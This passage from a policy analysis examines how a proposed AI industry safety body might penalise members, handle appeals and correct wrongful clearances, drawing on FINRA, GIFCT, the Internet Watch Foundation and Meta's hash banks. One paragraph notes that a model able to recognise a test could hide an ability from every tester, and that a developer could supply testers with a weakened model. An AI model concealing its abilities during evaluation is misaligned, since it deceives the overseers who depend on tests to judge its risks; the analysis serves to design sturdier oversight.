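GIFCT has even less power to punish its members. It checks applicants before admitting them, for instance on whether their terms of service ban terrorist content. After that, its strongest penalty is ending a membership, which cuts the platform off from the shared fingerprints and from alerts during an attack. That would inconvenience a company that wants to remove terrorist videos but would hardly affect one that had lost interest in removing them.

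The platforms that caused the most trouble often never joined. Islamic State relied heavily on the messaging service Telegram, which stayed outside GIFCT and for years also refused to join the Internet Watch Foundation. Telegram joined the foundation in December 2024, a few months after French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in an investigation that covered child abuse images, among other things. Other platforms had been sharing fingerprints for years without persuading Telegram to join, so the arrest very likely contributed to its decision.

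Members can leave a voluntary code just as easily. Twitter pulled out of the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and the other signatories could do nothing about it. European officials replied that the Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, would apply to Twitter from that August whether or not it stayed in the code.

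### The sum Company A would do

A company that treats a breach purely as a business decision will compare the gain with the expected penalty. If G is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance that the body detects the breach, the breach is unprofitable when p × F is greater than G, which means F must be greater than G divided by p.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Company A's new model earns $20 million a day, so releasing it 18 days early brings in $360 million. The company announced the launch, so the body was certain to find out, and p is 1. The penalty must therefore exceed $360 million.

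Suppose that submitting the virus test the company left out of its file would have delayed the release by 18 days, so that hiding it was also worth $360 million. If the body discovers such omissions one time in five, the penalty must exceed $1.8 billion to deter the company. A penalty of only $360 million would cost the company $72 million on average, leaving it $288 million ahead.

This calculation is rough. Some customers who bought early would have bought later anyway, and running a model costs money, so the true gain is smaller than the revenue. But customers who sign up during a three-week lead over a rival may stay for years. The calculation also leaves out harm. If the model helped somebody grow a dangerous virus, the damage would be unrelated to what Company A earned in March. Good people inside the company will not reason this way, but the rule has to work even when they are overruled.

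Better detection strengthens deterrence without a larger fine, because it lowers the penalty needed to deter a breach. If better access for examiners raised the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two, the necessary penalty would fall from $1.8 billion to $720 million.

FINRA's fines are much smaller than these amounts. Company A would take in as much as FINRA's 2025 total in fines in under four days. All the fines and disgorgement in the table, covering six years, add up to about $479 million, which would cover the penalty for the open breach but only about a quarter of the penalty for the concealed one. Company A's hypothetical revenue is not unrealistically high. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and a company with revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, more than FINRA fined the whole industry in 2025.

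A suspension would scale with a company's earnings better than a fine. If Company A had to withdraw the model for 18 days, it would lose about what it had gained, whether the model earned $2 million a day or $200 million, and nobody would have to estimate its profits. For a concealed breach with a one-in-five chance of discovery, the equivalent suspension would be 90 days. But a suspension would also hurt customers who had built products on the model, and they would complain to the body as well as to the company.

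However the fine is calculated, it has the same limit as the $50 million fine. If Company A would lose only $200 million by resigning, it will never pay more than that, so it would not find either breach worth preventing.

Members could raise the limit by paying a deposit when they join, which they would forfeit if they resigned during an investigation. A $500 million deposit would be enough for the open breach. American courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a party instead of compensating the other side, so the body's lawyers would have to draft the forfeiture term carefully. Companies would also need a good reason to pay the deposit.

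### What an AI company would not want to lose

SAFA would have no power to take a product off the market, so the penalty for leaving would have to come from people who control something AI companies need.

Certification is the option closest to SAFA's existing plans. SAFA could certify models or companies as well as auditors. Losing a certificate hurts a company only if its customers ask for one. Banks and hospitals might well ask, because their own regulators ask them about their suppliers, but someone choosing a chatbot for homework probably would not. A company that earns most of its money from consumers would therefore have less to lose by leaving than one that sells mainly to businesses.

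Insurance worked for INPO because the law requires a nuclear operator to have it. Most AI companies can choose how much liability insurance to buy, and the largest could carry the risk themselves. Insurers could still offer SAFA's members lower premiums, which would matter to a smaller developer. They would have influence over the big companies only if a legislature or a major customer required those companies to have cover.

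Cloud providers could do far more damage by cutting off a developer's computing. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. An AI developer would have more trouble replacing its provider, because far fewer suppliers have enough of the right chips. But Amazon acted alone, and if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body to cut off a company that competes with all of them, they would invite a justified antitrust case. The threat also would not work against Google, which runs its own data centres.

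Governments are large customers too, and an agency could decide to buy only from members in good standing. This requires much less than creating a new regulator, but the government would have to care more about the rule than about having the best model. Federal sales are also a modest part of revenue for companies that earn tens of billions of dollars elsewhere.

That leaves publicity, the only one of these that SAFA could use on its own from its first day. It could announce, for example, that Company A had released its model on day 12 of a 30-day review, and let customers, journalists and legislators react. Financial advisers' records are public, yet many offenders stay in work. Egan and colleagues think one reason is that less sophisticated customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. They found misconduct more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties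 with more elderly and less educated people. Business customers have lawyers who can interpret such announcements, so publicity would probably work on sales to businesses and much less on sales to the public.

INPO's experience suggests that SAFA should send the evidence to somebody who can act on it, such as the attorney general of a state that fines AI companies for breaking its safety laws. A dated receipt and a written finding from SAFA would save that office a lot of work. If the membership agreement let SAFA keep and share what it had collected, SAFA could still use the evidence after Company A resigned. Members would share less with a body that might report them, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. INPO seems to manage this problem by reporting members very rarely.

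### The companies outside

In April 2026, an article in Lawfare noted that every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which lacked only mandatory membership, legal authority and government oversight. Those are major gaps, but the Forum did get nearly all the big American companies to join. They may have joined so readily because the Forum cannot punish them, and a body with that power would find recruiting harder.

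The most immediate problem is Meta. The planners expect SAFA to start without it, and it may be slow to join given Zuckerberg's opposition to a federal body. Its absence would weaken the rule for everyone else. If the rival that launched during Company A's review was not a member, Company A lost sales by obeying a rule that did not bind its rival, and its managers would have had a reasonable argument for breaking the rule on day 12.

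Developers who release their models' weights are harder to punish, even if they join. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, so a suspension would accomplish nothing. A developer that gives the model away also has no daily revenue from it to lose. Any penalty would have to fall on another part of its business, and only rules that the developer obeys before release protect anyone. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will have little part in writing its standards. If that happens, it would be hard to ask those developers to accept penalties for breaking the standards.

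Chinese developers are foreign, and many are committed to publishing their weights. In July, as support was building for Hassabis's proposal, Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had stunned the industry with its Kimi K3 model and that President Xi had signalled continued support for open-source AI. Moonshot has no obvious reason to care whether an American industry body approves of it. Zhipu AI did sign the Seoul commitments, so Chinese companies do not refuse every international promise, but signing them required no sacrifice.

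Hassabis's original proposal partly addressed this problem with an eventual American ban on frontier models that had not passed the tests. The ban could be enforced against American cloud companies that host Chinese models and businesses that build on them, but it could not stop a person from downloading one at home. SAFA has no government behind it, so it cannot enforce a ban even against the companies.

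The holdouts also give members an excuse to leave. A SAFA member facing a $1.8 billion penalty could argue, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that careful companies lose ground to careless ones. The member would be partly right, and could point to Meta or Moonshot as examples.

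## Correcting wrong decisions

A penalty big enough to deter Company A would do great damage if the body imposed it by mistake. The body can also make the opposite mistake and clear a member that broke the rules. A company that is unjustly penalized knows it at once and has lawyers to complain. Hardly anyone complains about a wrongful clearance, because the company is content and the people it put at risk usually don't know there was a case. Appeals therefore correct unjust penalties much better than wrongful clearances, and a lax appeals process can produce wrongful clearances of its own. FINRA has run both a thorough appeals system and a lax one.

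### FINRA's appeals

Before FINRA can discipline a firm or a broker, federal law requires it to bring specific charges, allow a defence and keep a record. A panel of three then hears the case. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, two panelists come from the securities industry and are mostly current or former members of FINRA's committees. The third is a FINRA hearing officer. The panel must explain its decision in writing.

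A firm or broker who loses can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), a FINRA committee. FINRA's enforcement staff can also appeal if the panel clears someone, so the NAC can correct wrongful clearances too. According to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*, the NAC can reduce, cancel or increase a penalty, so a firm that appeals risks a heavier one. FINRA does not enforce the penalty until the NAC has decided.

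The next appeal goes outside FINRA, to the SEC, which can uphold, change or set aside the penalty. From this point the penalty applies during the appeal, unless the SEC suspends it. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a federal court of appeals.

The case of Frank Black, who owned a small brokerage called Southeast Investments, shows what this system can do and how long it can take. The history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026). FINRA charged Black and his firm in September 2015. The hearing panel fined them $243,000 and barred Black for life. The NAC cut the fines to $146,000, about half of it for false testimony and fabricated documents, and kept the bar. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and waited four and a half years for an answer while the bar stayed in force.

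In October 2023 Black sued FINRA and the SEC, arguing that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional. Less than six weeks later, the SEC decided his appeal, ruling that FINRA had handed over notes and a memorandum too late and that the error was not harmless. It lifted the bar, halved the fine and sent the charge of false testimony and fabricated documents back to FINRA, which dropped it in June 2025. Black's challenge to the remaining fine, for failures of supervision and email retention, was still before a federal appeals court in March 2026.

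The SEC found a serious flaw in a case that two FINRA tribunals had upheld, which is a good argument for having an appeal outside the organisation that brought the charge. Dropping the charge does not prove that Black was innocent. The delay is an argument against copying the rest of the process, since Black's wait at the SEC alone probably lasted longer than most frontier models stay on sale.

Expelling a firm is harder to undo than fining it, since its customers and staff will have gone elsewhere by the time it wins an appeal. One way to handle this is to postpone the expulsion until it has been reviewed. In March 2025, FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council upheld the expulsion of Alpine Securities, in business since 1984, but postponed it until the SEC had reviewed the case (InvestmentNews, *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities*, 2025).

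### Brokers who clear their records

A customer's complaint can appear on a broker's public record before anyone has checked it, and some complaints are false or name the wrong person. FINRA therefore lets brokers ask arbitrators to delete, or *expunge*, a complaint, but only if the claim is factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or if the broker had no part in the alleged misconduct.

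Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, collected 6,660 expungement requests that brokers filed between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made against brokers in that period. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits.

Brokers who had complaints expunged were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that not all of those complaints were baseless. One broker had a complaint expunged in 2011 and appeared to have a clean record until December 2012. He then received three more entries and was eventually barred from the industry.

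One weakness of this comparison is that the brokers who sought expungement were more likely to deal with retail customers (72 percent, compared with 36 percent of other brokers), and brokers with many retail customers may attract more complaints whether or not they deserve them. To test whether expungement itself had an effect, Honigsberg and Jacob needed to compare brokers who differed only in whether they had obtained it.

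FINRA's method of choosing arbitrators is partly random. A computer draws a list of candidates at random within a region. In a case with one arbitrator, the broker and the opposing party each get the same ten names, strike out up to four, and rank the others. The parties therefore influence the final choice, but not the original list. FINRA gave the researchers these unpublished lists. They calculated how often each candidate had granted expungement in other cases, and then how lenient each list was compared with other arbitrators in the same region and year. Because the lists were drawn at random, brokers who got lenient ones were no more likely to be innocent than brokers who got strict ones.

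On average, expungement led to 0.31 more years in which a broker had new allegations, counting those later expunged. It also made brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms. Honigsberg and Jacob suggest several reasons for the new allegations. FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, so a broker whose record has been cleared can expect a lighter penalty for the next offence. Getting away with misconduct may also make brokers bolder, and those who keep their jobs have more time to misbehave.

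These results apply to borderline cases, where a strict arbitrator would have refused expungement and a lenient one would have granted it. They also depend heavily on repeat expungements, and a broker who has won once may be quicker to apply again, so the extra allegations are not all proof of extra misconduct. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with a procedure that mostly cleared innocent brokers.

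Arbitrators probably approved so many requests partly because they often heard only one side. A broker could file a "straight-in" request against the firm where the dispute arose, without making the customer a party, and the firm often had little reason to defend a complaint about its own broker. Arbitrators granted 2,259 of 2,506 straight-in requests (90 percent) between January 2019 and August 2023, according to a count by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors (The DI Wire, 2023). Financial Planning's *PIABA implores states to quash broker disciplinary expungements* reports that arbitrators refused 31 percent of requests when customers objected and 10 percent when nobody did. Customers with stronger cases were probably more willing to object, which may explain part of the difference.

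FINRA changed the procedure in October 2023. Under the new rules, described in its *Regulatory Notice 23-12* (2023), three specially trained arbitrators decide each straight-in request. A computer picks them at random, neither side can remove any of them from the list, and all three must agree. Brokers have two years to apply after an arbitration or lawsuit closes, or three years after a complaint first appears on the record if there was no arbitration or lawsuit. FINRA also notifies state securities regulators, who can take part in the hearing and may oppose the request even if the customer has lost interest.

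The approval rate fell but has since risen. According to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, panels deciding straight-in requests under the new rules granted 38 of 62 in 2024 (61 percent), 174 of 254 in 2025 (69 percent), and 46 of 61 in the first two months of 2026 (75 percent). Brokers with weak claims may have stopped applying, so the rise does not necessarily mean that panels have become more lenient.

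Brokers' requests to expunge their FINRA records dropped by nearly 80 percent after the reforms, according to Rozen's *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms*, although new cases more than doubled from 144 in 2024 to 313 in 2025. Some brokers may also have applied elsewhere, since they can use a private arbitration service that, unlike FINRA, keeps its awards secret. They still need a court order before FINRA will delete anything, and FINRA can contest the request in court. *Stockbroker Secrets* (2024), a law review article, proposes moving expungement decisions to FINRA's disciplinary hearing panels, with review by the SEC and the courts.

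An AI industry body would face the same temptation if members could ask it to withdraw past findings. The company would argue for withdrawal, and the body might be glad to end the dispute. Someone else, such as a state attorney general or the customer who reported the problem, should have the right to oppose the request.

### How one wrong entry spreads

FINRA's mistakes at least stay attached to one broker or firm. When companies share decisions automatically, one company's mistake can reach all of them. GIFCT's database of hashes, the short digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, works like this:

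1. A member finds a video that it considers terrorist material, and software turns the file into a hash.
2. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the hash to the shared database with labels describing the content. The video itself and the user's details stay with the member.
3. Someone uploads a video to another member's platform, whose software calculates a hash and compares it with the database.
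4. If the two match, the second platform flags the upload for a person to review, and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

Some hashes match only identical files. Others, which GIFCT calls perceptual hashes, also match files that look similar. They catch cropped or compressed copies of a propaganda video, but they might also catch a news report that uses the same footage.

Suppose ten platforms share a database of 2 million entries, of which 0.5 percent, or 10,000, are wrong. If each wrong entry matches ten uploads on each platform, together they cause a million wrong matches. If each wrong entry were used only by the company that made it, they would cause 100,000. These figures are invented, and outsiders cannot replace the 0.5 percent with a real error rate because only GIFCT and its members can see the real database.

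A person reviews each match before a post is removed, so not every match leads to a removal. But if reviewers rejected 900,000 out of a million wrong matches, 100,000 legitimate posts would still be removed. A reviewer who sees that another company has labelled a video as terrorist propaganda may well accept that label.

Correcting the database is more efficient than correcting each removal, since deleting 10,000 entries would prevent a million wrong matches. But someone first has to find the wrong entries. According to GIFCT (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing some 408,000 distinct items. That is nearly six hashes per item, so removing one mistake may take several deletions. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but they had done so for only about 2 percent of hashes, nearly always to agree. The share was the same a year earlier,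 when GIFCT was already trying to find out what kept members from giving feedback (GIFCT, 2025).

Members sometimes remove hashes because they find an error in their own review, another member objects, or they decide that the meaning of the content has changed. They may also remove a hash because they no longer have the original file. This is a sensible precaution, because nobody can turn a hash back into a video, and a reviewer needs the original to check the entry. Companies that leave GIFCT lose access to its database, so X, a founder that left in 2025, can no longer correct any mistakes it made there.

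A user who thinks the database contains a mistake cannot appeal to GIFCT. GIFCT's *FAQs* direct questions about specific content to the member companies. To join, a company must be able to receive and act on user appeals, so a user can ask the platform that removed a post to restore it. If the platform agrees, it may leave feedback on the hash, and the company that added the hash may then remove it. Both steps are optional under GIFCT's description of the process, so a user who wins an appeal on one platform may have to appeal again on another.

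### The Colombian police cartoon

The clearest public evidence of how a matching database goes wrong comes from Meta. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook removed the post because it matched an image in a Meta "bank", an internal collection of hashes used to find prohibited content. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations.

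The user appealed and lost, this time because Meta decided that the cartoon broke its rules on inciting violence. Of the other users whose copies Meta had removed, 215 appealed and 210 won, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). But the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could match new posts, until the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, took up the case. Meta then removed the cartoon from the bank, restored the user's post and reversed the other removals.

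The cartoon was probably only in an in-house bank, according to the digital-rights group CDT (2022), and GIFCT's members do not have to remove matching content, so the case is not evidence about GIFCT's database. But Meta had more control over its bank than GIFCT has over a database that many companies share, and it still failed to connect the appeals with the entry that had caused them. An alert about the unusual number of successful appeals reached Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image.

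The Board recommended that Meta review the bank entry itself when a high rate of appeals succeed, set time limits for these reviews, and publish error rates. Meta accepted most of the first two recommendations in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone has looked at it again. It refused to publish error rates for its banks, saying they could confuse people without more context.

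An AI body could easily copy the circuit breaker. If several members successfully challenged findings based on the same test, the body would stop using that test until someone had checked it.

### A Wikipedia page on a blocklist

The Internet Watch Foundation corrected a much more visible decision within days. British internet providers block web pages that the foundation lists as containing illegal images of children. On Friday 5 December 2008, several large providers began blocking a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original cover showed a naked girl. *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* reported the following Wednesday that the block had also stopped British users from editing Wikipedia (MarkJ, 2008). After Wikipedia complained, the foundation used its appeals procedure and took the page off the list.

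The foundation reversed its decision even though it still considered the image "potentially in breach" of the Protection of Children Act, according to The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008). Its appeals procedure could therefore consider more than whether the analysts had applied the rule correctly.

A quick reversal was likely because Wikipedia is famous, its editors noticed the side effects immediately, and a single organisation kept the list and could remove the page for every provider at once. Meta could have removed the Colombian cartoon from its own bank just as easily, but the user who appealed was not famous, and only three people had seen the post. The foundation's quick response to Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence of how it treated the owner of an obscure website, who might not have known why visitors had disappeared.

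A frontier AI company would be in Wikipedia's position, since it would know immediately that the body had held back its model, and it could get the attention of the press and politicians. People affected by a dangerous model that the body had cleared would be more like the Colombian user.

### Models wrongly held back and wrongly cleared

If testers wrongly conclude that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the body delays its release, the developer loses income and perhaps its lead over a rival. The public loses too, for example if the model would have helped hospitals or found security flaws before criminals did. The developer can show that the testers were wrong by running the same test properly, if it knows what the test was. Secret tests, which Hassabis favours, would make that difficult. The body could instead let a second tester, bound to the same secrecy, repeat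 the work and report to the appeal panel.

If the testers miss a hazard and the body clears the model, the developer has no reason to object. Outsiders will probably find out only when someone misuses the model or a researcher happens to discover the hazard. By then, thousands of businesses may depend on the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

A mistaken clearance can also spread as a wrong hash does, because insurers, banks and government buyers may rely on it without testing the model themselves. The 30-day rule that Company A broke also exempts updates that are only slightly better than the reviewed version, so a model cleared by mistake could have several successors that nobody reviews. The body would need to record which versions depend on each clearance, so that it can withdraw clearance from all of them at once.

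Because nobody will appeal against wrongful clearances, the body has to look for them itself. It could retest a random sample of cleared models a few months after release, when testers have learned better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A serious incident should automatically reopen a review, and outside researchers who submit evidence should be able to request one. The body should also publish how often retests overturn a clearance, since otherwise it could claim a perfect record without ever checking.

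Some results, like those of Anthropic's biological tests, will not settle whether a model is dangerous. An industry body that must answer yes or no would then risk approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. A body without that restriction could approve the model for a limited time or for certain customers, and review the decision when it has better evidence.

### One tester or three

Using several testers reduces the chance of a wrongful clearance, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each tester misses a given hazard one time in five. If all the companies use one shared tester, it would pass about 25 out of 125 dangerous models. If three testers check each model independently, all three would miss the hazard in about one of the 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent).

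Real testers are unlikely to be that independent. They read the same research, use many of the same public benchmarks and recruit from the same few laboratories. They depend on the developer for access, so a developer that supplies a weakened version of its model misleads all of them at once. A model that can recognise a test and hide an ability may do so whoever is testing. Testers may also use the same AI systems to read their results. METR and Redwood Research used an OpenAI model to read most of the records in the Hugging Face investigation.

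Suppose instead that half of each tester's misses come from hazards that no current method can detect. All three testers miss these hazards, which make up 10 percent of the total. Each tester also misses another 10 percent independently of the others, and the chance that all three miss the same one this way is about 0.1 percent. The three testers together would then miss just over 10 percent of hazards instead of 0.8 percent, and hiring a fourth would make almost no difference.

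Meta's experience with the cartoon supports the same conclusion, though it concerns images rather than AI tests. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered that kind of bank. The cartoon was added anyway, and Meta then rejected the first user's appeal. Reviewers who work for the same company, with the same training and instructions, can easily make the same mistake.

More testers also mean more false alarms. If each of three testers independently flags 5 percent of safe models by mistake, and one flag is enough to stop a release, the body will hold back about 14 percent of safe models. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate these delays but let many more hazards through. A reasonable compromise is for one flag to trigger further testing with a deadline instead of an immediate ban.

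SAFA's planners have been debating whether to add their own tests to those of CAISI, the government's testing unit. The calculations support adding them if SAFA uses different methods and its staff reach their conclusions before seeing CAISI's. Repeating CAISI's tests with more computers would help much less. SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors carries a similar risk, because a detailed common checklist would teach them all to overlook the same things.

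### Company A's appeal

Suppose the body suspends Company A's model for 18 days because the company released it early, then adds another 18 days because it believes the company released a stronger model in place of the one it had submitted. The body's testers had bought an ordinary customer account, asked both versions the same questions and found that the version on sale was much better at biology.

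Company A appeals. It admits releasing the model early, since the receipt and the launch announcement prove it, but denies replacing the model. It says that both versions use the same files, and that customers get better answers because the product lets the model reason for longer.

The appeal panel should not include anyone from a rival company or anyone who took part in the first decision. The body could draw the panel's members at random from a list of retired judges and technical experts, as FINRA now does with its expungement arbitrators, and let neither side strike names. The panel asks a tester who has not worked on the case to compare the files on Company A's servers with the fingerprint that the body recorded on 2 March, and they match. When the tester gives both versions the same time to reason, the difference in ability disappears. The panel cancels the second suspension and upholds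 the first.

The body also has to decide whether a suspension applies during an appeal. If it starts at once and Company A wins, the company will have lost $20 million a day for nothing. If it waits, Company A has a reason to prolong the case until the model is nearly obsolete and suspending it costs little. A 14-day limit on appeals would help. The company could keep selling during that time if it paid its revenue from the model, at most $280 million, into an account that it would forfeit if it lost. This arrangement would be acceptable in a dispute about dates, but if testers had found evidence of a serious hazard, the model should come off the market until the panel decided.

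Company A's successful defence also showed that the reviewers had tested the model with less time to reason than paying customers get, and so had underestimated its ability in biology. Company A did not break the rule, which requires a fingerprint of the files but does not mention settings. But the review was inadequate, so the body should test the model again as customers use it and check any other models it reviewed in the same way.

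Suppose the panel clears Company A of concealing the virus test it left out of its file, because the manager testifies that the test was badly designed and nobody contradicts this. Company A will not appeal, so the body's investigators should be able to, as FINRA's can. They should also be able to reopen the case if new evidence turns up within, say, two years. A member of the biology team who still has the February results would then have a reason to come forward.

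## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

When the appeal panel cleared Company A over the missing virus test, hardly anyone outside the company and the industry body knew there had been a case. To judge that decision, or the body in general, an outsider would first need to know the rules and who proposed them, since knowing who asked for a loophole often explains it. They would need the number of checks as well as the number of breaches, because ten breaches in ten checks is far worse than ten in a thousand. They would also need to know the penalties, the decisions the body later reversed, and the offenders' names, because customers cannot react to a breach without knowing who committed it.

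### What FINRA publishes

FINRA publishes most of this, largely because federal law requires it to. When it wants to change a rule, it files the proposal and its reasons with the SEC. The SEC publishes the filing, and anyone can send comments, which go online. FINRA filed one version of its expungement reform in 2020, withdrew it in 2021 and filed a revised one in 2022, so a reader can compare the two. The filings show less about who originally wanted a rule, because FINRA's board meets in private.

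FINRA also publishes its complaints, settlements and panel decisions, with names, in a searchable online database. Its free BrokerCheck service shows a broker's past employers, customer disputes and regulatory penalties, except for complaints that arbitrators have expunged. Most cases settle, and a firm that settles usually neither admits nor denies the findings, so the public gets FINRA's account of what happened and little of the evidence.

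This openness has caused FINRA some embarrassment. Egan and colleagues could trace 1.2 million advisers, and Honigsberg and Jacob could count expungement requests, because FINRA had published most of the records. If it had kept them private, outsiders would have found it much harder to show that expungement was failing.

FINRA keeps its examination reports confidential and does not name firms that receive a cautionary action letter, its informal warning for lesser faults. A customer can therefore learn that FINRA fined a firm, but not that its examiners had warned the firm for years beforehand. FINRA does publish an annual report on the faults its examiners commonly find, without naming the firms.

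The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the rest, because the Act covers federal agencies and FINRA is a private corporation. Asking the SEC for its copies seldom helps, because the Act exempts reports that agencies use to supervise financial institutions. The 2009 review of FINRA's failures over Stanford and Madoff is public only because FINRA chose to publish it. SAFA would also be outside the Act, and since it would have no equivalent of the SEC to file its rules with, it would publish only what its founders chose.

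### What GIFCT and Lantern count

No law requires the content-moderation consortia to publish, but two of them, GIFCT and the Tech Coalition, issue yearly transparency reports. The Tech Coalition's report covers Lantern, a programme through which companies share "signals" of child sexual exploitation, such as web addresses, hashes and account names. The table compares GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) with the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

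| | GIFCT | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39 | 31, including three financial institutions |
| Items shared | About 2.4 million hashes in the database, 123,500 more than a year earlier | 983,602 signals during 2025 |
| What members did with them | No figure | Action against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content |
| Items removed | Typical reasons, but no figure | 44,210, by type but not by reason |
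| Wrong entries, or wrong action against users | No figure | No figure |
| Users' appeals | No figure | No figure |
| Checks on members | No figure | 30 of 31 completed the yearly training and review; the other had just joined |
| Penalties for members | No figure | No figure |

GIFCT's most prominent statistic, the number of hashes in its database, is a poor measure of its work. Footage of one killing, in Udaipur, India, in 2022, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about a twentieth of the database, presumably because people kept altering the video and members hashed each new version. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. Nearly all the new hashes may have been variants of old items, or members may have removed about as many items as they added. Readers cannot tell which without a figure for removals.

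GIFCT's yearly reports do not always match. Its *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) lists seven attacks that set off its emergency procedure that year, including ones in Mumbai and Aleppo. The 2025 report's list of all activations includes only five for 2024 and omits Mumbai and Aleppo. GIFCT may simply have revised its categories.

GIFCT discloses little about its members. It has a programme that helps them keep meeting its admission criteria, but it does not publish how many have failed to do so. When X left in 2025, GIFCT explained that the company wanted "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts".

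The Tech Coalition is more forthcoming. It names eight companies, including Adobe, Cloudflare, OnlyFans and Zoom, that had enrolled in Lantern but were not yet contributing regularly. This exposure is mild, since enrolling and then doing little is not an offence, but GIFCT's report has nothing like it.

Lantern's results are harder to interpret. Signals shared in 2025 make up nearly half of all those shared since the programme began in 2023, but the accounts that companies acted on in 2025 make up less than a fifth of the total. Lantern may have become less effective, or companies may have changed how they count. The Tech Coalition says that 26 companies reported results, which is voluntary, and warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how they track outcomes. Some figures are also inconsistent. The number of accounts appears as both 31,504 and 31,485 in the same report, and the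 Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* swaps the figure for web addresses with the figure for pieces of content.

The lack of an error rate is more serious. When a company withdraws a signal from Lantern, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal, so its records cannot show how many of the 44,210 withdrawn signals were mistakes and how many were merely out of date. Signals from Meta led the payments company Block to close 18 Cash App accounts and report them to the authorities. There is no sign that Block was wrong, and Lantern requires every company to investigate for itself before acting. But an innocent customer in the same position could lose a payment account and come under suspicion of a terrible crime, and nobody outside can tell how often that happens.

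### Douek's argument against content cartels

Douek coined the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate oversight. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Platforms sometimes need to cooperate. Terrorist groups that lose their accounts on one service move to another, and small companies can't build good detection tools. JustPaste.it, a Polish site run by one man, became popular with supporters of Islamic State. Before it got help from GIFCT, one of its options was to remove everything in Arabic.
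2. Cooperation began with images of child abuse, which almost everyone can agree on how to define. It then spread to terrorist material, which journalists and researchers have good reasons to share, and politicians and researchers have proposed extending it to disinformation and hate speech. Mistakes become more likely as definitions become more contested. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses.
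3. Sharing spreads a mistake to more platforms and hides who made it, so the user has nobody to hold responsible.
4. Companies get credit for cooperating whether or not it works. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added over 800 hashes, and no outsider could check whether these included legitimate news reports.
5. Small companies lack the time to check every match, so the largest companies end up deciding for everyone. To the public, this can look as if many companies had independently reached the same view.

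She concludes that cooperation is legitimate only if independent experts can audit it, users can challenge a joint decision in one place, and the published figures are verifiable and reward accuracy. Counting new hashes, for example, rewards members for adding hashes whether or not they are the right ones.

The claim about small companies has the weakest support, because it rests largely on JustPaste.it's experience and a remark by Facebook's head of counterterrorism. The rest has held up well. GIFCT's first transparency report, in 2019, was only about 1,500 words long. Its recent reports contain far more detail, but the growth of the database is still among their main figures. In 2024, researchers from START, an American centre for the study of terrorism, worked with GIFCT on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT promised to implement them during 2025,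 but its report for that year contains no error rate.

The first of the consortia's two main replies is that secrecy protects users' privacy. GIFCT points out that a hash carries no link to a user or to the platform it came from. This does protect users, but it doesn't explain the missing error rate, because a percentage contains no user data either. Privacy laws do make the rate harder to measure, because they require members to delete the original files after a time.

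The second reply is that openness helps the people the consortia are trying to stop. If GIFCT published its hashes, a propagandist could keep altering a video until it no longer matched. Douek accepts that privacy and evasion limit what platforms can publish. But evasion is a reason to hide the entries, not the error rate, because knowing that 1 percent of the entries are wrong would not help anyone get a video past the software.

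Douek also noticed a problem with voluntary openness that applies to AI. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google all removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Only Twitter released its data. Researchers found innocent accounts among those it had removed, and Twitter received most of the criticism, although the other two may have made the same mistakes. A company that publishes more than its rivals can therefore expect to look worse. An industry body could solve this by making all its members publish the same kinds of information on the same day.

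### The Frontier Model Forum's progress update

The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It describes which kinds of information the agreement covers and what the Forum plans to do next, but it doesn't let readers verify anything about how well the sharing works.

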